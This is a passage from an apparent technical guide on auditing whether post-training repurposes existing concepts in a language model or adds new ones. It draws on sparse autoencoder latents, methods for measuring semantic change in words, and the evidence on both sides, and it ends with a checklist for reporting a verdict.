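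Even a latent that represents a single concept can change because of a different concept. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an explanation of unexpected fine-tuning effects in which amplifying one feature also amplifies others whose directions overlap with it. An auditor should therefore check whether any latent with an overlapping direction has changed more than the one under study.

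Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes. If the verdict is the same at three sizes, the choice of SAE probably didn't determine it. If the verdict changes, the auditor can treat a group of related latents as the unit of analysis, or report that the case is undecided.

### Counting senses

Linguists avoid some of these difficulties by asking which senses a word has gained or lost, instead of whether it is still the same word. In *ConShift* (Arrington, Gruppi and Adalı, 2025), the researchers group a word's uses into senses, learn a vector for each sense in each period and align the two periods with Procrustes. Two senses match if the distance between them is below a threshold. The matches then determine the type of change:

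- A later sense with no earlier match is gained.
- An earlier sense with no later match is lost.
- An earlier sense that matches two or more later ones has broadened.
- Two or more earlier senses that match a single later one have narrowed.

On 60 Spanish words, the best version had an F1 score (which penalises misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1) of 0.431 for gained senses and 0.630 for lost ones. The best competing systems scored 0.591 and 0.688. Gained senses seem harder to detect. Their equivalent in models is a new kind of trigger, which is usually what an auditor cares about most.

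A pooled dictionary could give the base model a few meaningless firings of a concept that it lacks. One of the errors arose in a similar way, when Arrington and colleagues grouped uses of "plane" from both periods together. The method found an aircraft sense in texts from 1810–1860. Its nearest neighbours there included "whist" and "old-fashioned", so it matched nothing in the later texts, and the method reported the loss of a sense that had never existed. Grouping each period separately fixed this.

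The word "record" shows that even this approach depends on a threshold. It had one sense in the earlier texts and three in the later ones. Only the later sense for court proceedings matched the earlier sense, and the distance between the two was just below the threshold. Arrington and colleagues describe the overall change as broadening, while the SemEval data set lists "record" as having gained a sense.

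*Underlying Dimensions in Semantic Change* argues that counting a word's senses misses gradual changes in its use. "Meeting" still means an organised gathering, but it now often appears with "Zoom", "virtual" and "hybrid". The paper proposes labelling several aspects of each use, such as its grammar and the words that typically appear near it, and measuring how the distribution of each aspect changes. A latent for requests could change in the same way, still firing on requests but mostly on different ones. Whether that counts as a new kind of input depends on how finely the auditor groups the contexts, so the auditor has to fix the grouping before looking at the results.

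Researchers have partly applied sense counting to latents. The tied crosscoder separates the contexts a concept gained from those it lost, but it doesn't identify broadening or narrowing. A natural extension would be to apply the full set of rules, treating a latent's groups of contexts as senses.

### Where new words arise

Another idea from linguistics is to predict where additions will appear. In *Where New Words Are Born*, Ryskina, Rabinovich and colleagues (2020) tested whether new words fill gaps between existing meanings and whether they appear in topics people increasingly write about. They selected 1,000 nouns that were more than 20 times as frequent in American texts from 1990–2012 as in texts from 1800–1989. They paired 720 of these with control words of similar length and frequency whose use had been stable.

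They then projected the new words' vectors into the older space with Procrustes. For each word, they counted the older words within a given cosine similarity and measured how steadily those neighbours had become more frequent over 18 decades. New words had fewer neighbours than the controls, and their neighbours were growing faster in frequency. "Renewables", for example, landed near "synfuel" and "natural-gas". Frequency growth was a significant predictor at every neighbourhood size, while the evidence that new words had fewer neighbours was less consistent.

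A later study, *From sunblock to softblock* (Ryskina, Gormley and colleagues, 2026), confirmed both patterns in published writing. In 260 million tweets, new words again had fewer neighbours, but the evidence for growing topics was weaker. The study also classified how people had formed the new words. In published writing, most reused old parts but still count as new words: 45% were compounds such as "laptop" and 29% were derivations such as "wellness". Only 4% were existing words with new senses.

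For models, the corresponding prediction would be that added concepts appear where the base dictionary has few latents, or near latents that fire increasingly often during post-training. The studies of latents described earlier don't test either possibility. A test of the first could easily become circular, because an auditor who accepts a latent as new only when no base latent points in a similar direction will find new latents only in sparse regions. The test would have to identify additions in another way, for example by planting them.

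### The case for repurposing and the case against

Several kinds of evidence support the view that post-training mostly repurposes or amplifies what the model already has. Researchers have traced backtracking, refusal and answer formatting largely to directions that earlier versions of the models already had. In a brief review of earlier work, Kassem and colleagues write that fine-tuning mainly modulates existing circuits. *Neural Thickets* (2026) finds many good specialists for different tasks near a pretrained model's weights, and describes this as consistent with post-training selecting skills the model already has.

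Prompting can sometimes improve a model's performance almost as much as training does. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's score on school mathematics problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, while reinforcement learning reached 76.0% without examples. On a harder test, examples raised the score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning reached 61.4%. The base model therefore seems to have already had most of what it needed for the easier problems, but training may have added something new for the harder ones.

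Theory supports both repurposing and adding concepts. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which a feature with zero strength at the start of post-training stays at zero. For example, if a feature's strength is the product ab of two weights, each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so neither can move when both are zero. Post-training can then reduce its loss only by distorting existing features.

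*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves the opposite for a different kind of network, where fine-tuning can learn a feature that was absent from pretraining while leaving the old ones intact. The number of examples needed grows at most linearly with the dimension d and doesn't depend on how many features the network has already learned. The two results show that both outcomes are possible, but not which is more common in practice, because both networks are far simpler than a language model.

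The strongest empirical evidence against reuse comes from Shi and colleagues, who found that supervised fine-tuning produces many latents that seem almost exclusive to the tuned model, although their crosscoders can make old concepts look new. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), which used synthetic data to control what models knew, also provides evidence against reuse. It found that reinforcement learning can build new skills, but only if the base model already has the simpler skills they require. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly argues that reweighting existing behaviour can't explain all the gains from reinforcement learning, because models can learn to combine skills in ways they previously couldn't.

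People on both sides could accept these last findings and still disagree about whether they show mere reuse. Someone who counts a new combination of existing parts as an addition would take them as evidence against it, while someone who counts only new parts would take them as evidence for it.

The definition of a capability has a similar effect. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) speaks of elicitation when training makes behaviour that was already accessible more reliable, and of creation when it expands what the model can reach. But what is accessible depends on how many attempts one allows. If a base model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

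1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 0.001 probability of solving a problem on each independent attempt before post-training, its chance of solving it at least once is 6% in 64 attempts and over 99% in 5,000. The same training could therefore count as creation when the earlier model is tested with 64 attempts and as elicitation when it is tested with 5,000. Neither label establishes whether a concept is new, because a model could learn to reach new solutions with old concepts.

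The choice of dictionary can also bias the verdict. Frozen base dictionaries make reuse look more common, and so do standard crosscoders, because they favour shared latents. An L1 penalty makes additions look more common. The type of SAE also affects which latents seem to have changed. The study of reinforcement learning trained five types on the same activations and compared the directions that had strengthened most. Among the sparse types, the best matches had a cosine similarity of about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions. Between sparse and dense types, the matches were close to random. All five types still showed formatting getting stronger and problem content getting weaker, so this broad finding is more reliable than the identity of any single latent.

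Definitions and dictionaries explain only part of the disagreement. Once everyone agrees on the terms, experiments can determine whether the base model represents a particular property anywhere and whether a direction has the same effect in both models.

### What to report

A report of a repurposed or added concept should give enough detail for someone else to reach the same verdict or challenge it. It should state:

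- which two checkpoints the auditor compared, and what training came between them;
- the texts, prompt format, layers and token positions;
- the type and size of each dictionary, the models whose activations it was trained on, and its reconstruction error on both models;
- what counted as one concept and as a new kind of input, and how the auditor treated new combinations;
- where the auditor searched for the concept in the base model, and how strong a concept the search could have found;
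- examples of inputs that the latent kept, gained and lost, including weak activations;
- the effect in each model, with doses and results for random vectors;
- the same measurements for the controls, and how many latents the auditor examined before choosing this one;
- the verdict, and which result would change it.

For the invented latent, the finding could read: "Post-training repurposed the school-marking concept. The latent now also fires on requests for feedback, which make up 40% of its firings, up from 2%. In neutral copies, they make up at most 3%. Adding the latent now causes the model to give praise. A pooled dictionary gives the same result. We would withdraw this verdict if a separate latent accounted for the new firings."
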